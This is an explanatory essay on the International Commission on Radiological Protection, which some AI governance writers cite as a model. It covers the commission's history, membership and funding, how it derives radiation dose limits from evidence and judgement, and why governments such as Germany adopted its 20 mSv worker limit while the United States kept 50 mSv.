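# The International Commission on Radiological Protection as a model for expert-led AI standards

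## What the ICRP is and how it became the authority on radiation safety

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a scientific charity that recommends how to protect people and the environment from ionising radiation. It is registered in England and Wales, has an office in Ottawa, and has no legal power to impose its recommendations. The best known of these are dose limits, the highest doses that a worker or a member of the public may receive from regulated sources in a set period, excluding medical treatment. In *Governance*, its own account of how it works, ICRP leaves regulation to national bodies but says that legislation in most countries closely follows its recommendations. The safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, also draw heavily on ICRP's recommendations, and a 1992 observation on the International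 Labour Organisation's radiation convention refers to them by name.

Some people who work on AI governance cite the ICRP because it looks like a working example of what they want, which is for independent experts to propose a safety threshold and for governments to write it into law even though they are not obliged to. These citations are few and mostly brief.

### Radiation, harm and the sievert

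Ionising radiation has enough energy to knock electrons out of atoms. It includes X-rays, gamma rays and the particles that radioactive materials emit, but not visible light or radio waves. In living tissue, the loose electrons break chemical bonds, including bonds in DNA, and this can do harm in two different ways.

A large dose of radiation kills many cells at once. Skin reddens and blisters, hair falls out, and a large enough dose to the whole body causes death within weeks. Specialists call these injuries tissue reactions. Each appears only above a threshold dose and gets worse as the dose rises further.

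Cancer works differently, because a cell that survives with damaged DNA may give rise to a tumour years or decades later. The dose affects the odds of getting cancer but has little bearing on its severity. Specialists call this a stochastic effect, meaning one governed by chance. Doctors generally cannot tell whether radiation caused a particular tumour, so researchers have to look for extra cases in large groups of people. At low doses the extra cases, if there are any, are very hard to find.

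The sievert (Sv) is a unit of dose weighted for expected harm, and everyday doses come in thousandths of it, millisieverts (mSv). The calculation starts from the absorbed dose, which is the energy that radiation leaves in each kilogram of tissue; one joule per kilogram is one gray. It then applies two sets of weights:

$$E = \sum_T w_T \sum_R w_R \, D_{T,R}$$

Here $D_{T,R}$ is the absorbed dose in tissue $T$ from radiation of type $R$. The factor $w_R$ reflects how much damage each type of radiation does per joule. It is 1 for X-rays and 20 for alpha particles, the heavy particles that radon and plutonium emit. The factor $w_T$ reflects how much each organ contributes to the total harm, and its values add up to 1 over the whole body. So one milligray of alpha radiation to the lungs alone, where $w_T$ is 0.12, comes to 1 × 20 × 0.12 = 2.4 mSv, roughly what an average person gets from natural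 sources in a year. The ICRP chooses the weights, which suit long-term risks, chiefly cancer. For burns and radiation sickness, specialists use grays instead.

### A profession protects itself

Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays in late 1895, and reports of injuries began within months. In February 1896 a Dr Dudley and a colleague at Vanderbilt University X-rayed Dudley's head, and his hair fell out. The engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one of his fingers and developed pain, swelling and blisters. Clarence Dally, an assistant of Thomas Edison who had tested X-ray tubes on his own hands, died of cancer in 1904 after surgeons had amputated both his arms. Many physicians nevertheless believed that X-rays had no effect on the body.

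The profession took about thirty years to organise. Radiologists discussed international protection standards at the first International Congress of Radiology in 1925. At the second, in Stockholm in 1928, they set up the International X-ray and Radium Protection Committee, which later became the ICRP. Its chairman was Rolf Sievert, the Swedish physicist after whom the sievert is named, and George Kaye of Britain's National Physical Laboratory provided much of the drive. Another founding member, Lauriston Taylor, was 26 and led the X-ray group at the US National Bureau of Standards. He is the subject of a study by Dimitrokali and Rentetzi (2025), *Lauriston Taylor*.

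The committee's first recommendations called for shielding, a working day of no more than seven hours and a month's holiday a year, but set no dose limit. The founders came from the hospitals and measurement laboratories where people handled X-ray tubes and radium, and they wanted to protect their own colleagues. That probably made agreement easier, because the radiologists who had to put up with thicker screens and shorter hours were also the people whose hands the screens would protect, and hardly anyone outside the profession had a stake.

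Before the war the committee did very little. It met for a single day at each of the congresses in Paris (1931), Zurich (1934) and Chicago (1937), and the congresses paid for it. In Zurich, the Swiss hosts insisted on four of the committee's eleven places, and the German authorities replaced the German member, who was Jewish, with someone of their own choosing. The committee responded by adopting rules that gave it full control over its future membership, and the ICRP still chooses its own members.

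### Reactors, fallout and a new audience

The Second World War interrupted the meetings. When the radiology congress convened again, in London in 1950, Taylor and Sievert were the only pre-war members still active. By then far more people were working with radiation, and with more kinds of it, because the weapons programmes had brought reactors, particle accelerators and many new radioactive isotopes. Taylor gave the committee its present name and reorganised it as he had already reorganised its American equivalent, the National Committee on Radiation Protection. Its six new subcommittees included one on neutrons, which had not yet been discovered in 1928, and one on radioactive waste.

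The commission was still an expert body writing for people who worked with radiation, but fallout changed that. Through the 1950s, atmospheric nuclear weapons tests scattered radioactive material over whole populations, who had not chosen the exposure and got nothing from it. Geneticists also worried that doses far too small to make anyone ill might still harm later generations. The commission's established members did not fully welcome the geneticists at first. In February 1951 Taylor wrote to the commission's secretary, Walter Binks, that the subcommittee on external dose was a little heavy on the genetics side, and suggested adding two radiologists to balance it.

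The geneticists still won the public argument. In its 1954 recommendations, the ICRP proposed restricting the general public's exposure for the first time. It also conceded that no level above natural background was absolutely safe, so the aim was to choose a practical level at which the risk was negligible. This was a large step for a committee that had started out preventing burns, because doctors can look for the threshold at which burns occur, whereas whether a risk is negligible depends partly on who is judging.

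The ICRP also had competition. In 1955 the United Nations created UNSCEAR, a scientific committee that assesses the evidence on radiation but does not recommend limits. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Medical Research Council each published a major report on radiation hazards, and in 1957 the IAEA was founded. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi describe intense rivalry among committees with overlapping work, and write that establishing a role for itself was one of the ICRP's greatest challenges.

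The ICRP became the authority on radiation safety mainly by forming ties with newer international organisations. In 1956 it held its first formal meeting apart from the radiologists' congress, in Geneva, and became affiliated with the World Health Organization (WHO). The following year the WHO and UNSCEAR pressed it to disclose everything it had decided at that meeting, which led to the 1958 recommendations usually known as Publication 1. It established formal relations with the IAEA in 1959. The Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, provided funding. No government or treaty gave the ICRP a legal mandate, then or later.

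Within about a decade, the ICRP's readership had changed almost completely. The 1928 committee wrote for radiologists, who were free to ignore its advice and would bear the consequences themselves. By 1960 the ICRP was writing for ministries and nuclear operators, on behalf of a public that had mostly never heard of it. The people writing the advice had changed much less. Taylor, for example, was the ICRP's secretary from 1938 to 1950, worked for the US government until the mid-1960s, chaired the American national committee until 1977 and also sat on a federal advisory committee on radiation. He maintained that these roles did not conflict. Dimitrokali and Rentetzi find that governmental and non-governmental posts in this field were often hard to distinguish. From the late 1960s, critics accused the ICRP of favouring the nuclear industry.

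The organisation has been fairly stable since. A reform in 1962 created four committees, and a fifth, on the environment, was later added and then disbanded. The ICRP fully restated its system of radiation protection in 1977, 1990 and 2007, and is now revising the 2007 version.

### Who sits on the commission

The Main Commission, which has a chair and up to twelve other members, is the governing body. It sets policy, approves every report and serves as the charity's board of trustees. Four standing committees below it cover effects, doses, medicine and application. The committees had 31 task groups below them at the end of 2025, each normally set up to write a single report. A small Scientific Secretariat in Ottawa runs the daily business.

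The ICRP describes itself as a community of about 350 experts from around 40 countries. In its annual report for 2025, ICRP (2026) puts the number at 430, including the junior researchers it mentors. Only about 80 people hold elected seats: thirteen on the Main Commission and eighteen on each committee, with the four committee chairs counted in both. Nearly everyone else serves on task groups. The committee on doses has members from the United States, China, Russia and Ukraine, but the membership as a whole leans heavily towards rich countries. Excluding mentees, ICRP (2025) listed 179 members from Europe, 87 from North America, nine from South America and five from Africa in its annual report for 2024.

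Elected terms last four years. The current one began on 1 July 2025, and the selection went as follows:

1. The ICRP opened nominations in late 2024. ICRP (2024) asked for two nominators, a profile and a short CV for each candidate, by 31 January 2025.
2. The outgoing Main Commission elected the new one. The announcement of the result, ICRP (2025), calls the commission a "self-perpetuating board", and that is accurate: no government, professional society or UN agency has a vote.
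3. The new members took their seats in July, under the same chair as before, the German physicist Werner Rühm.

The outgoing commission had twelve members. The new one has thirteen, eight of whom served in the previous term. The other five were each already on a standing committee. This pattern results from the 1934 rule, still in force ninety years later. The rule keeps governments from planting people on the commission, as intended, but it also means that a scientist who thinks the whole approach is mistaken has to win over the people who built it before getting a seat.

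Task groups are easier to join. When the commission sets one up, it calls for expressions of interest and picks members from those who respond, according to ICRP's *Open Opportunities*.

### Who pays

The ICRP's budget is small. The Charity Commission's *Financial history* of the ICRP, from its public register, lists income of £690,030 and spending of £731,500 for 2024, the latest year with full accounts. Spending also exceeded income in 2022 and 2023.

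The ICRP reported income of C$1.243 million for 2024, of which C$1.085 million (about 87%) was voluntary contributions and C$152,000 was royalties on publications. By its own calculation, contributions made up 79% of its regular income from 2016 to 2020, so its dependence on donors appears to have grown.

The ICRP's donors are organisations with an interest in radiological protection, many of them public bodies. The ICRP breaks its contributions down by region and type of organisation, so sums for individual donors are easier to find in the donors' own records. For example, Canada's nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, is giving C$229,900 between June 2025 and March 2028 under its *C-2026 ICRP Contribution Agreement*. That averages a little over C$80,000 a year, equal to 7 to 8% of the contributions the ICRP received in 2024. Slides from a 2019 talk by the ICRP's then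 chair, available from the Nordic nuclear safety research body NKS, list the Chinese Society of Radiation Protection, the Danish radiation protection authority and Russia's Southern Urals Biophysics Institute among the regular supporters.

Regulators that help fund the ICRP later turn its advice into rules, which puts both in an odd position. As a safeguard, the ICRP accepts contributions only on the explicit understanding that they cannot influence its programme of work or its choice of members.

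The accounts also leave out most of the cost of the work. Members are unpaid volunteers, so their employers (universities, hospitals, regulators, research institutes) often pay for their time. The secretariat has had about five full-time paid employees, and other organisations lend it staff, such as an assistant scientific secretary from the Japan Atomic Energy Agency.

### How a report gets published

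The ICRP starts a report by setting up a task group on a defined question. The group drafts the text with support from a technical secretary and may hold open online workshops, as the group on low-dose risk did in 2025.

The draft then goes to the relevant standing committee or committees. Most drafts also go to several outside organisations and individual experts for critical review. Some of these organisations have formal relations with the ICRP and can advise the Main Commission and attend committee meetings. There were 36 organisations with this status in 2024, including the World Health Organization.

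Next, the ICRP posts the draft on its website for public consultation, and anyone may comment. The ICRP held its first public consultation in the late 1980s, some sixty years after its founding, on the draft of its 1990 recommendations. Consultations became routine only once the internet made them practical. They are now required for every report in its journal, *Annals of the ICRP*, though the commission also describes an exemption for drafts that are almost entirely tables of computed values.

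Finally, the Main Commission, which has thirteen seats, reviews the text and approves it for publication. Outsiders can object at several points in the process, but they have no vote on this approval. Task Group 97's report on the disposal of solid radioactive waste at or near the surface went through the whole process and was published as Publication 159 in January 2026. The next general recommendations, which will replace those of 2007, will also need the Main Commission's approval.

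## How evidence and judgement become a dose limit

The ICRP recommends that a worker receive no more than 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, and a member of the public no more than 1 mSv a year. The worker limit dates from 1990 and the public one from 1985, and *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (Publication 103) retains both. To set these limits, which no experiment could have produced, the commission starts from cancers among people who received large doses, extrapolates to small doses, estimates the risk per sievert and then decides how much risk is too much. Only the last step is openly a value judgement, though several of the earlier ones also depend on choices.

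### Evidence from Hiroshima and Nagasaki

Most of the evidence comes from the Life Span Study, which has followed survivors of the two atomic bombings since 1950. Researchers estimate each survivor's dose from where the person was and what shielded them, then compare cancer rates at different doses. The group is large, includes both sexes and all ages, and did not receive the radiation as treatment for an illness. Even so, in their 2003 report on about 86,600 survivors, Preston and colleagues attributed only about 440 of the 9,335 deaths from solid cancers (tumours, as opposed to leukaemia) to radiation.

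The survivors also differ from the people the limits protect. They received their dose almost instantly, while a nuclear worker accumulates one over decades. *Areas of research to support the system of radiological protection* (Laurier, Rühm and colleagues, 2021) calls it controversial whether slow exposure causes fewer cancers than fast exposure at the same total dose. It also calls applying one population's risk estimates to another uncertain, which matters because ordinary cancer rates in Japan differ from those elsewhere.

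INWORKS, a study of about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, offers a more direct test. It pooled their employers' dose records and reported in 2023 that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray of accumulated dose, with a 90% confidence interval of 27% to 77%. At 100 milligrays, that is an increase of about 5% over the usual rate. The result came too late to influence the 2007 recommendations.

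### A straight line down to zero

The ICRP assumes that below about 100 mSv in a year, each increase in dose raises cancer risk proportionally, and that no dose is free of risk. This is called the linear no-threshold (LNT) model.

The ICRP halves the survivors' risk per unit of dose before applying it to small or slow doses, because it judges that these do less harm. Animal experiments generally show a two- to threefold reduction. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies combined animal and survivor data and divided the risk by 1.5, the most likely value in a range of 1.1 to 2.3. The ICRP continued to divide by 2, which it describes as a "broad whole number judgement".

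Dividing by 1.5 instead of 2 would raise the estimated risk of solid cancer by a third, and not dividing at all would double it. By comparison, the ICRP's overall cancer coefficient changed by less than a tenth between 1990 and 2007, after many more years of follow-up. INWORKS gives little support for any reduction, since its estimate of risk per unit of dose is no lower than the estimate from the atomic-bomb survivors.

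### The risk per sievert

To attach a risk to a dose, the ICRP needs a single number for exposures that may reach different organs and involve different kinds of radiation. This number is the effective dose, the sum of absorbed doses weighted by type of radiation and by tissue, expressed in sieverts. In the 2007 recommendations, bone marrow, colon, lung, stomach and breast each have a weight of 0.12, the liver and thyroid 0.04, and the brain and skin 0.01. The ICRP had raised the weight for the breast from 0.05 in the 1990 recommendations and cut the weight for the gonads from 0.20 to 0.08, so the same exposure can give a different effective dose under the two editions. Nobody can measure effective dose directly, but a worker's badge gives an approximation.

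The ICRP calls this harm detriment, and calculates it by weighting each type of cancer by how often it kills, how much it reduces quality of life and how many years of life it takes away. How bad a survivable cancer is compared with a fatal one is partly a question of values, so the coefficient already includes some ethical judgement before anyone discusses a limit.

The 2007 coefficient for cancer is 5.5% per sievert for the whole population and 4.1% for adult workers. Harm to later generations adds 0.2% and 0.1%, respectively. Studies have not shown such harm in humans, but the ICRP includes it because radiation causes it in animals.

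For one member of the public who receives 1 mSv, the cancer calculation is

$$0.001\ \text{Sv} \times 0.055\ \text{per Sv} = 0.000055,$$

or about 1 chance in 18,000. For a worker who receives 20 mSv every year from 18 to 65, it is

$$0.020\ \text{Sv} \times 47 \times 0.041\ \text{per Sv} \approx 0.039,$$

or about 1 chance in 26. That is a substantial risk, although very few workers spend a career at the limit.

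The two results are averages over both sexes and a range of ages, and the ICRP advises against applying them to individuals. Women and children face higher risks than the averages. The coefficients also have no error bars because, as Laurier and colleagues point out, the calculation of detriment does not currently account for the underlying uncertainties.

The ICRP also warns against multiplying tiny doses by huge populations. If 18 million people each received 1 mSv, the coefficient would imply about 1,000 cases of cancer harm, and the commission considers such totals too uncertain to use in public health planning. Setting a limit involves the same multiplication, which is slightly awkward. The best defence of using it there is probably that a cautious guess is good enough for deciding how much shielding to build, even if it predicts poorly how many people will fall ill.

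### How much risk is too much?

No coefficient can determine whether 1 chance in 26 is tolerable. In the early 2000s, an expert group at the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency considered the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk. It concluded in Nuclear Engineering International that the boundary "is not a scientific question" and that the ICRP's explanation of its limits relied too much on science and too little on social judgement. The group still wanted limits, because regulators need numbers.

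For most of its history, the ICRP had no risk estimate to judge when it set dose limits. The table gives its main limits in modern units, using the ICRP's later estimates for the early figures.

| Year | Workers | Public |
|---|---|---|
| 1928 | Shorter working hours, equivalent to about 1,000 mSv a year | None |
| 1934 | About 200 mSv a year | None |
| 1951 | About 3 mSv a week | None |
| 1956 | 50 mSv a year | 5 mSv a year |
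| 1977 | 50 mSv a year | 5 mSv a year |
| 1985 | 50 mSv a year | 1 mSv a year on average |
| 1990 | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 in any one year | 1 mSv a year |
| 2007 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The limits of 1934 and 1951 were based on the idea that radiation doses below some threshold are safe. Support for this idea weakened in the 1950s, as doctors found excess cancers among American radiologists and the first signs of excess leukaemia among atomic bomb survivors.

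The ICRP first quantified the risk of cancer in its 1977 recommendations. For workers, it used a death risk of 1 in 100 per sievert and compared the resulting risk with that in "other occupations having high standards of safety", where accidents killed at most about 1 worker in 10,000 a year. At the dose limit of 50 mSv a year, the calculated risk was 5 in 10,000, five times that level. But the average dose in a workforce under such a limit was about a tenth of the limit, so the average radiation worker's risk was 0.5 in 10,000, well within the range for safe occupations.

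The commission had much discretion in this comparison. It chose which occupations to use, and it compared them with the average radiation worker instead of the most exposed one. It also compared cancers that appear late in life with accidents that kill people at any age. In October 1974, while this work was under way, the ICRP's secretary, David Sowby, wrote to a colleague that the resulting limit for the whole body "exactly equals the one we have had for the past two decades". This may have been a genuine confirmation of the old limit, but it is also what one would expect if people with such freedom in their assumptions already had a number in mind.

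### Why the limits fell in 1990

The commission had not expected to need lower limits. It changed its mind mostly because of new work on the bomb survivors. From 1981, researchers at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California and elsewhere recalculated the radiation that the bombs had released, and found far fewer neutrons at Hiroshima than in earlier estimates. Longer follow-up of the survivors also revealed more cancers. Together these findings raised the estimated risk per unit of dose.

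Public concern was also growing. In 1969 two Livermore scientists, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, told a US Senate subcommittee that the guidelines for public exposure were much too lax. The debate that followed was mainly about routine releases from nuclear power stations. The accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 made people more aware of the danger, but seem to have influenced the limits less than the survivor data did. It is hard to say how much public opinion influenced the commission, but the aims of ICRP's *1990 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* (1991) include taking account of "trends in the setting of safety standards" as well as new biology.

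For workers, the commission wanted to keep the total dose over a working life below about 1 Sv, and 47 years at the new limit of 20 mSv a year comes to 0.94 Sv. The new limit was a large cut in dose, but the calculated risk at the limit was higher than before. The 1990 coefficient for adult workers was 4.8% per sievert, so a worker at the new limit ran a risk of nearly 10 in 10,000 for each year of work, against 5 in 10,000 at the old limit on the 1977 figures. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the 1990 coefficient also gives some weight to non-fatal cancers, but the 1990 figure would still be higher if it counted only fatal cancers. Keeping to the risk that the ICRP accepted in 1977 would have meant a limit nearer 10 mSv. The science explains why the limit had to come down, but the commission had to use its judgement to decide how far.

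The public limit had a different history. In the late 1970s the ICRP was already advising that people exposed year after year should receive no more than 1 mSv a year, and in 1985 it made this the main limit. It justified the number by comparing the risk with those people accept in everyday life. Natural sources other than radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, also give a typical person about 1 mSv a year, so someone at the limit receives about that much again.

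### A ceiling on top of a duty to go lower

If no dose is free of risk, staying under a limit cannot be enough, so the limit is only one of the three principles in the ICRP's system.

The first principle is **justification**: any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. The ICRP regards some uses, such as adding radioactive substances to toys or jewellery, as unjustified in all but exceptional circumstances, however small the dose.

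**Optimisation** applies to whatever passes that test. The likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their doses should all be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and societal factors into account. The wording of this rule has softened over time. The ICRP called for doses at "the lowest possible level" in 1954, "as low as practicable" by 1959 and "as low as readily achievable" in 1966. The present wording dates from 1973. The option with the lowest dose is not always the best. For example, ALARA does not require another metre of concrete if it would cost millions and barely reduce doses.

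**Limitation** caps the dose any one person can receive from all regulated sources together. It protects individuals because optimisation might minimise harm across a whole workforce but still give a few people most of the dose. Since several sources may expose the same person, the ICRP also recommends lower ceilings for single sources, called dose constraints. For waste disposal, the constraint is about 0.3 mSv a year for a member of the public.

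So 20 mSv is not the point at which radiation becomes dangerous, and a plant that keeps its workers at 19 mSv when it could easily manage 5 is not following the recommendations. The levels also depend on how easily a source can be controlled. The ICRP's 2007 recommendations allowed countries to set a reference level for radon in homes as high as 10 mSv a year, ten times the public limit. Ten millisieverts from radon are no safer than ten from a power station, but the radon is already in the house, whereas a regulator can control a power station before anyone builds it. For similar reasons, reference levels in emergencies can go up to 100 mSv.

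### The dispute over LNT

The biological case for LNT is that a single track of radiation can break both strands of a cell's DNA in a way that the cell often repairs badly, and one badly repaired cell can start a tumour. Halving a small dose halves the number of cells hit, so it should roughly halve the risk. Laurier and colleagues also see growing evidence from studies of people that cancer risk rises with dose down to about 100 milligrays or less. When the INWORKS researchers looked only at workers' doses below 100 milligrays, the estimated risk per gray roughly doubled, although with a much wider margin of error.

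Opponents reply that ordinary metabolism damages DNA all the time, and that cells repair the damage or destroy themselves. A small dose may even stimulate these defences. In 2005 the French academies of science and medicine argued on such grounds for a practical threshold. Opponents also point to parts of Kerala in India, where people live with several times the usual background radiation and researchers have found no clear excess of cancer. In studies of workers, the effects at low doses are so small that a modest difference in smoking could produce them. If the risk at low doses is zero, money spent on reducing those doses further is wasted.

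The ICRP's answer to the point about cell repair is that its coefficients come from human data, so they already include whatever repair does in the body. This answer works well at doses where there are human data, but not at 1 mSv, where there are practically none. The commission itself considers it unlikely that anyone will ever verify the model unambiguously.

If 40% of people get cancer anyway, researchers comparing an exposed group with an unexposed one would need roughly 125,000 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the excess that the linear no-threshold (LNT) model predicts at 100 mSv. They would need about 12 million in each group at 10 mSv and over a billion at 1 mSv. Long before studies reached that size, differences between the groups in smoking, diet and diagnosis would obscure the excess.

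LNT also has a practical advantage, whether or not it is true. If risk is proportional to dose, a regulator can add up doses from different sources and deal with each source separately. With a threshold, the harm from a power station's emissions would depend on the dose its neighbours had already received from other sources.

LNT seems a reasonable rule for regulators but a weak basis for predictions at very low doses, so the ICRP's description of it as "prudent" is about right. The dispute matters less for the worker limit than for the public one. A career at 20 mSv a year adds up to nearly 1 Sv, and there is plenty of evidence from the survivors at that level, though the effect of spreading the dose over decades is still in question. The 1 mSv public limit depends almost entirely on LNT, as do the strictest standards for waste and contaminated land.

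### The next revision

The ICRP is now reviewing the whole system. Its leaders opened the discussion with *Keeping the ICRP Recommendations Fit for Purpose* (Clement, Rühm and colleagues, 2021), which calls the system robust but proposes a long list of things to reconsider. One idea is to calculate detriment separately for males and females of different ages, and to average only when setting limits. This would show openly that young children face more risk than adults. Another is to count diseases of the heart and circulation as part of detriment, which would probably raise the coefficients.

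The review also covers the value judgements. *Revisiting Tolerability and Reasonableness in the System of Radiological Protection* (Schneider, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) treats which doses people can tolerate as a question central to the whole system. The ICRP has a working party on dose limits, which was among the topics of an April meeting of its committee on radiation effects (ICRP, 2026). In May the committee on doses discussed a proposal for the dosimetry part of the new recommendations (ICRP, 2026). Some of the supporting work is still at an early stage, and at least one report is not due to reach its critical reviewers until 2027.

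A separate planning group is responsible for the timetable, and the ICRP has said publicly only that the review "will take several years". The 1990 recommendations came 13 years after those of 1977, and the 2007 recommendations came 17 years later. Clement and colleagues estimate that the work on the last revision took about a decade. At that pace, a review that began in 2021 would finish around 2031, when the present worker limit will be more than forty years old.

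## Why governments follow a body without legal power, and where they depart from it

German law forbids employers from exposing a radiation worker to more than 20 mSv in a year without special permission. The ICRP chose that number, but several other institutions had to act before it became binding.

### How 20 mSv became law

| Step | Who decides | Worker limit | Binding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSCEAR's 1988 report | Scientists from member states' delegations | None, only risk estimates | Nobody |
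| ICRP's 1990 recommendations | The Main Commission | 20 mSv a year averaged over five years, at most 50 in any one year | Nobody |
| IAEA's Basic Safety Standards, 1996 | The IAEA's Board of Governors and the co-sponsoring organisations | The same | The IAEA, and states in projects it assists |
| EU directive, 1996 | National ministers in the EU's Council | 100 mSv in five years, at most 50 in any one year | Member states |
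| EU directive, 2013 | National ministers in the EU's Council | 20 mSv in any one year, with limited exceptions | Member states |
| German ordinance of 2001 and act of 2017 | The federal government, then parliament | 20 mSv a year, with limited exceptions; the act also sets 400 mSv over a working life | Employers |

UNSCEAR currently has 31 member states, and each sends a delegation of scientists. In a 1988 report, the committee estimated a much higher cancer risk from radiation than it had in 1977, and the ICRP relied heavily on that report two years later. Governments therefore appoint the people who assess the evidence, but have no say over the ICRP members who then decide how much risk is acceptable.

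Officials from IAEA member states comment on drafts of the Basic Safety Standards, and the agency's 35-state Board of Governors approves them. Five other organisations co-sponsored the 1996 edition, including the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organisation, so health and labour ministries get the same dose limit from the bodies they normally deal with. The current edition, from 2014, keeps that limit. The standards do not bind member states in general, but a country that wants the IAEA's help with a radiotherapy clinic has to apply them to that project. The International Labour Organisation's radiation convention adds a little more legal force. The roughly fifty countries that have ratified it must review their dose limits in the light of current knowledge, and the 1992 observation on the convention referred them to the ICRP's new limits.

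In the EU, the ICRP's recommended dose limit becomes binding law. The Euratom Treaty of 1957 requires common basic standards for radiation protection. The European Commission drafts them after consulting a group of scientific experts, the European Parliament gives an opinion, and ministers vote. Member states must then change their laws by a deadline, and the Commission can take a government that misses it to the EU's Court of Justice. Germany cut its dose limit from 50 to 20 mSv in 2001, eleven years after the ICRP's recommendation.

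Any of these institutions could have picked a different number. They adjusted the averaging rule, and Germany added a lifetime cap that is not among the ICRP's limits, but they kept the limit of 20 millisieverts a year. They probably did so mainly because copying a limit is easier than working one out, which takes epidemiologists and dosimetry specialists whom most governments do not have. A government with its own number would also have to explain to its workers why it differed from everyone else's.

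### The United States keeps 50

The United States has the specialists and its own advisory body, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, which grew out of Lauriston Taylor's national committee and was chartered by Congress. Yet its annual dose limit for workers is still 50 mSv.

*Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in July 2026, describes how the NRC has used the ICRP's recommendations. The NRC, which regulates civilian nuclear power and radioactive materials, adopted most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations in 1991, just as the ICRP was replacing them. It also accepted the 1 mSv public limit, which the ICRP had published in 1985, early enough for the drafters to use. It declined to adopt the 20 mSv worker limit, citing its own regulatory experience.

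The NRC's staff tried again after the ICRP's 2007 recommendations, proposing to align American rules with them. In 2012 the commissioners allowed work on updating the methods for calculating dose but not on a lower limit for workers. A call for comments in 2014 drew 90 individual comments and about 3,000 form letters. Most opposed the revision, largely because the writers doubted that the safety benefits justified the cost. The NRC dropped the whole effort in 2016.

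The NRC was just as unwilling to loosen its rules. In 2015 it received three petitions against the LNT model, based on the theory that small doses are good for people. Among other things, they asked the NRC to raise the worker limit to 100 mSv, raise the public limit to the same level (a hundredfold increase) and abolish ALARA. The NRC refused in 2021 because no authoritative scientific advisory body, American or international, supported that theory as a basis for regulation.

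So until recently the American departure looked more like inertia than disagreement with the ICRP's science. It still matters in theory, because under the ICRP's 2007 coefficient, a worker who received 50 mSv every year from age 18 to 65 would have a cancer risk of about 1 in 10 from that exposure, compared with 1 in 26 at 20 mSv. Hardly anyone receives close to 50 mSv a year, which is also the NRC's reason for leaving the limit unchanged.

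### Respect for experts, or the politics of institutions?

Daniel Serwer, a former American diplomat who has written a history of radiation protection, thinks governments follow the ICRP because they respect it. He describes its members as an epistemic community, meaning a network of experts whose recognised knowledge gives them influence over policy. He argues that their expert standing was necessary but not enough to produce good limits. Other professional bodies challenged the experts, the public put pressure on them, and the resulting limits were acceptable to people outside the profession. He considers the resulting system universally legitimate, though it has no legal authority and countries apply it unevenly.

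The events before 1990 fit this quite well. In 1987, while the ICRP was still considering the new data on the bomb survivors, Britain's National Radiological Protection Board advised employers to keep workers' average doses below 15 mSv a year. When the ICRP later cut its own limit, it was following a respected national body, and it did not cut as far. Serwer also points out that countries with no members on the commission accepted the lower limits, though they had no legal duty to do so. He attributes this to respect for independent expertise.

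Some historians put much more weight on states and their institutions. Rentetzi, in *The Politics of Radiation Protection*, calls the field "highly political, ideological" and a matter of multinational diplomacy. She introduces a set of historical studies with several examples that sit badly with a story about respect for experts:

- After the war, American, British and Canadian experts settled new standards among themselves at three conferences, the last of them outside New York. The three governments ran the weapons laboratories and the new nuclear industries that the standards would apply to.
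- The first head of the World Health Organization, Brock Chisholm, wanted to treat protection from radiation as part of a human right to health. Linda Richards argues that he failed because American models of risk dominated the discussion, and because the United States was the organisation's main funder.
- When Spain bought a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, safety rules and working practices that were new to Spanish engineers came with it, as Ana Romero de Pablos describes.

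Rentetzi also argues that the IAEA, which she describes as primarily a political and diplomatic organisation, gradually took the lead in radiation protection and displaced the ICRP and other bodies.

"Displaced" seems too strong a word for the choice of dose limits, since the IAEA uses the ICRP's limit for workers, but it is about right for getting those limits into law. The ICRP's expert standing explains why its limit is widely accepted and has no serious rival, but not why Germany adopted it and the United States did not. Both countries had plenty of experts and were well represented on the ICRP. The obvious difference is that Germany belongs to a union whose treaty requires common standards, while the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could decide alone, and its commissioners had to be convinced that a change was worth the money.

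The Spanish case raises a further problem for Serwer, because an outside observer can't tell whether a country adopted the ICRP's numbers out of respect for the ICRP. It may have adopted them because they came with the reactor or with the IAEA's help, without anyone there having formed a view of the ICRP.

### Objections to the ICRP's legitimacy

The commission's members choose their successors, which would be hard to defend in a body that made law. The usual defence is that if governments picked the members, each would send someone to protect its own industry or weapons programme. Public consultation helps correct errors and weak arguments, but it does less to correct an outlook the members share, since they decide which comments to accept.

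A related complaint is that the ICRP is too close to the professions it advises. Karl Morgan, who ran radiation safety at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and sat on the commission for about two decades, became one of its harshest critics for this reason. Jim Malone, a medical physicist in Dublin, examines the question more systematically in *X-rays for medical imaging*, partly because the commission "has made much of its independence". He judges that independence by whether members had conflicts of interest, whether they were free to act, what the commission's publications show about its culture, and how well it looked after patients.

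Advice can be good even when it is self-interested. Malone finds the first recommendations, from 1928, "clearly advocacy on behalf of a specialist group". The profession was also seeking training and recognition at the time, and nobody yet declared conflicts of interest. He still thinks the recommendations were commendable, and that without them fear of injury might have led doctors to abandon X-rays. Malone also thinks protection in medicine still has significant deficits. The dose limits exclude patients for a decent reason, since a fixed limit could deny a patient a scan that would save their life, although a suspicious reader could take the exclusion as a favour to doctors.

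The best evidence against industry capture is probably the commission's 1990 decision to cut the dose limit for workers by more than half, even though some members had resisted a lower limit. This evidence is not conclusive, because the commission also accepted a higher calculated risk than it had in 1977.

The ICRP's conditions for donors address the risk that a donor will buy a conclusion. They do less about a subtler financial pressure, which arises because a regulator or nuclear laboratory is unlikely to lend its staff for years to an organisation whose work it finds useless or hostile.

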